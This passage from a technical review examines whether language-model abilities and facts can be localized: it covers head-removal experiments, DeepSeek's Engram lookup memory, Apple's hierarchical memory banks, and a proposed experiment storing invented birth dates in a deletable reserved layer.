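In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) asked whether a gain in some ability comes from a small part of the model. They looked for attention heads whose removal improves performance. For each task, they tested removing each head alone, took the ten best candidates, tried all groups of up to three, and measured the best group on new examples.

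| Model and task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after removing up to three heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, arithmetic | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 68.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, arithmetic | 89.5 | 90.9 |

The gains on the other eight combinations of model and task were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues use a small attention model trained on two tasks to explain how such heads could arise. The model receives the same signal, either +1 or −1, in both tasks. It should ignore the signal in task A and multiply it by some number, say 2, in task B. Training on both tasks equally leads to a compromise, in which the model multiplies the signal by 1 in both.

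| Invented case | Squared error on task A | Squared error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads present | 1 | 1 |
| Head that carries the signal removed | 0 | 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates the signal on which the two tasks conflict in particular heads of this simplified model. Removing such a head helps one task and harms the other. So ordinary training can sometimes put behaviours in separate locations, at least when two tasks conflict.

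This provides little evidence about whole layers. The proof concerns a model with one attention layer, and the experiments remove heads after training instead of training chosen layers to do something new. Removing a whole layer would probably also remove useful computations along with the harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their theory gives one possible mechanism and does not identify what caused the gains in the real models.

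### Memory modules at set depths

The closest thing to a layer that holds facts is a large lookup table, which some recent models have at particular layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup module that DeepSeek developed.

At each token, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each group into row numbers in its tables. "Albert Einstein" always leads to the same rows, whatever the question. The rows together form a vector e. The model compares this vector with the residual stream h to decide how much of it to use:

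gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d)

change to the stream = gate · V e

K and V are matrices that the model learns, d is the length of the vectors being compared, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate lets the model ignore a row that doesn't fit the context. (The original version also mixes in values from nearby tokens, which the formula leaves out.)

Cheng and colleagues built a 30-layer model with Engram at layers 2 and 15. Engram's tables held 5.7 billion of the model's 26.7 billion parameters. They compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, trained on the same text. The Engram model scored 5.0 points higher than the comparison model on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge. This suggests that Engram's main benefit was not extra room for facts.

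When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in the finished model, the model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

This large drop has another possible explanation. Engram also recognises names, and its gate often opens at the end of one, such as "Alexander the Great". A model that always had this help in training may never have learned to join the parts of a name well without it. Switching Engram off would then prevent the model from looking up facts about a person, even if those facts were stored in later MLPs. Reading comprehension would suffer less because the answer is in the text, where attention can copy it. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching the module off puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

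Their other measurements also fit this second explanation. The fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the comparison model, which suggests that Engram does some of the assembling of names and phrases that early layers would otherwise do. To find out whether it also stores dates, a researcher could replace the rows for "Albert Einstein" with those for "Niels Bohr" and see which answers change, then try to rewrite Einstein's rows so that only his year of birth changes. If this second edit succeeded, it would show that the rows can control the date, but later layers might still hold a copy.

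In a 12-layer model, a single module worked best at layer 2. At layer 1, attention has not yet brought in information from other tokens, so the gate has no context to use. Deeper modules come after the model has already done much of its processing. Splitting the same capacity between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better, with a loss of 1.768 instead of 1.770. The difference is tiny, but it gives no reason to expect better prediction from putting all the memory in one layer.

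DeepSeek has since used the design on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters of Engram memory in two modules, at the second and fifteenth layers. It says these positions were chosen to balance memory use across the machines that train the model. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), this version adds the gated value directly to the stream, without the original mixing of nearby tokens. That would make it easy to remove the module's contribution for a chosen name, but erasing a row can still affect unrelated phrases that share it.

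In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple aimed more explicitly to separate facts from other abilities. They give Einstein's date of birth as an example of a fact that a small model on a phone doesn't need to keep loaded. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the division twice more. Each group has its own block of extra MLP neurons. For each text, the model loads only the blocks for that text's groups, and no other blocks learn from it.

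A base model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on tests of specific knowledge. With a bank of 4.6 billion memory parameters, of which it loaded 18 million at a time, it scored 39.2% when only the memory was trained and 40.3% when the base model was trained as well. Freezing the base model therefore lowered the score by about one point, a small loss in return for knowing that the new knowledge is in the memory bank.

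The researchers also tested removing knowledge. A model with 410 million base parameters gave the atomic numbers of elements with 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 20% when they blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched each question. The result, which they describe as preliminary, shows that the knowledge was fairly concentrated, though the blocked parts probably also held a good deal of other chemistry.

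The same study shows why adding a memory does not remove knowledge from the rest of the model. Llama 3.2 1B gave 96.6% of atomic numbers correctly before the researchers froze it and added a memory, and it scored the same afterwards. Deleting the memory would leave all of that knowledge in place.

Apple's design separates facts by topic rather than by layer. The extra neurons widen the model's existing MLPs, so no topic has a layer of its own. Einstein's date of birth would probably share its memory blocks with the rest of his biography and with facts about other physicists. To remove everyone's date of birth, an engineer would have to change many blocks, each of which also holds other facts.

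### A proposed test with dates of birth

These studies give no direct evidence on whole layers, because none of them trained a whole transformer layer to hold a chosen behaviour, deleted that layer, and then measured what the model had lost and what it could still recall. The experiment proposed below would do this with dates of birth. Nobody has run it, and its sizes and thresholds are suggestions.

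The training text would be invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, covering 100,000 people with several differently worded versions for each. Birth dates would again be drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities. Each biography would also give the date the person joined their employer, drawn from the same range. The model would then have to learn to write dates even without the birth dates, so only the link between a person and their birth date would need its own place.

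The model would have eight ordinary layers and one reserved layer between the fourth and fifth. Each layer would have 8 heads and 2,048 MLP neurons, with a residual stream of 512 dimensions. A switch s would control the reserved layer:

stream after the layer = stream before + s · (what the layer adds)

When s = 0, the model skips the layer. Storing 100,000 random dates takes about 1.6 million bits, since each date takes log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits. The reserved layer has about 3.1 million parameters, so it would have to store roughly half a bit in each. A pilot run should check that the layer can store this much, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the layer was too small.

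| Training text | Reserved layer | What training scores | What training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies without the birth date | Skipped | Every token | Ordinary layers |
| Labelled birth-date sentences | Active | The birth date only | Reserved layer |
| Unlabelled biographies with the birth date | Active | Every token | All layers |

Keeping the first two kinds of text separate stops the ordinary layers from using the reserved layer's output at a person's name to recall that person's employer or city. Training should start with the first kind of text alone, because Pouransari and colleagues found that training memories worked better after the base model had already trained for a while.

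The researchers should run the experiment three times, hiding the labels for none, 10% and 50% of the people. With no labels hidden, the ordinary layers are never trained on birth dates, so deleting the reserved layer will remove all the dates. This run tests only whether the reserved layer can learn the dates by itself. The runs with hidden labels test whether the reserved layer absorbs the unlabelled dates or the ordinary layers learn them too.

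The most important control would have the same reserved capacity spread over every layer. Each of the eight ordinary layers would get one extra head and 256 extra neurons, which adds up to exactly the 8 heads and 2,048 neurons of the reserved layer. The same rules would decide when these parts are active and when they learn. Three further controls would help to interpret the result:

- a model with the same nine layers but ordinary training, to show how much damage deleting this layer does anyway
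- a model that skips the reserved layer equally often but at random, to show whether it matters that skipping depends on the text
- a model that never sees a birth date, to show how quickly retraining can teach the dates from nothing

After training, the researchers would ask the model for each fact in new wording, first with the reserved part on and then with it off. They should score the day, month and year separately, since a model that has lost the full date may still give the right month more often than chance.

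| Measurement | Counts for a separate layer | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Birth dates, layer on | At least 95% correct, about the same as the spread control | Much lower than the spread control |
| Birth dates of unlabelled people, layer off | Close to chance | Well above chance, and higher than in the spread control |
| Joining dates, cities and employers, layer off | Within one point of the score with the layer on | A clear drop |
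| Retraining on some of the birth dates | Other people's dates do not return | Dates that were not in the retraining text return |

If the model recalled birth dates poorly with the layer on but well in the spread control, that would probably be because recall needs new capacity at several depths. If both versions leaked unlabelled dates equally, the problem would be the labels or absorption, not the use of a single layer.

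Good scores would still not show whether the layer stores the dates or only helps other layers find them. To test this, the researchers could freeze the ordinary layers of the model with no hidden labels and train two new reserved layers, each on a different set of invented birth dates for the same people. Swapping the two layers should change every birth date to the one in the other set and no other facts. This avoids the problem of different conventions that Gygli and colleagues met, because both layers would fit the same frozen model.

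A further test would show how many steps of recall the reserved layer performs. The researchers could stop all later heads from reading the name and ask for the birth date again. If the model still answered correctly, the reserved layer's heads must have fetched the name and its MLP must have looked up the date at the end of the prompt, unless an earlier layer had already carried the name there. If the model failed, the reserved layer had probably written the date at the name and relied on later heads to carry it to the end. They could also try the reserved layer as the model's second layer and as its last. As the last layer, it would have no later heads to carry the date, so a correct answer would require it to do more of the recall itself.

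Even a clear success would apply only to random dates in very regular text. The next version should therefore include indirect evidence such as "she turned 30 in 1987", first as unlabelled training text and then as test questions. This would test whether the ordinary layers can infer birth dates that were meant to be stored only in the reserved layer.
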